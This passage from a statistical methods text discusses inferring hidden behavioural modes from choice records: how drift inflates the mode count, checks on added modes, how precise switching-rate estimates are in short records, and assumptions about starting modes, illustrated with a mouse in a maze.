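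Gradual change has a similar effect. In the earlier example of a drift from 0.9 to 0.2, replacing the drift with two constant levels lowered the log-likelihood by only 2.4 units over 100 choices. Three levels would lower it by 1.1 and four by 0.6. If the drift is slow enough, the gains from extra levels outweigh the penalty for placing the extra switches. A longer record of slower drift therefore supports more modes, and the count never settles because a gradual drift has no true number of modes.

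Before accepting an added mode, the analyst can check what it does. If its policy nearly matches an existing mode's, it is probably compensating for a poor rule about how long modes last. If the modes always follow one another in order and their policies change a little each time, drift is the more likely explanation. The analyst can also simulate records from the smaller model and compare their run lengths with the real ones. If the simulated runs vary much more in length, a better duration rule may remove the need for the extra mode.

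### Short records and unknown starting modes

The theorems assume many independent records, but one long record can replace them if the rules stay constant and the demonstrator keeps returning to every mode. Each stretch of four steps then serves as a separate record. This doesn't work for a mode that occurs only once, such as an initial phase of learning the maze.

The precision of the estimated transition probabilities depends more on the number of switches than on the number of steps. If modes last 20 steps on average, a record of 14,000 steps contains about 700 switches. An analyst who could see those switches could estimate the overall switching rate to within about 4%. If modes last 50 steps on average, a record of 500 steps contains about ten switches, and the error rises to about 30%. If modes last 1,000 steps on average, 91% of 100-step records contain no switch, so slow switching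 looks almost exactly like a fixed type.

As in Arcidiacono and Miller's bus simulation, the starting modes also matter in short records. If every record begins in the left-leaning mode, perhaps because the experimenter starts every session the same way, and each mode has a 0.9 probability of continuing at each step, the demonstrator spends an average of 87% of the first four steps in the left-leaning mode, compared with 50% in the long run. An analyst who assumes that the record starts at the long-run average can match the 87% only by inferring that the right-leaning mode is six to seven times as likely to end at each step as the left-leaning one, when both are equally likely to end. Over 500 steps the share is 50.5%, so the assumption causes very little error.

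The analyst doesn't have to make that assumption. Kasahara and Shimotsu leave the starting distribution free, and Hu and Shum show that the same few periods of data that determine the transitions also determine the joint distribution of the hidden and observed states at the start. Both results require many records. A mouse watched for one night started only once, so its data can be evidence of which mode it started in, but not of how often it would start in that mode on other nights.
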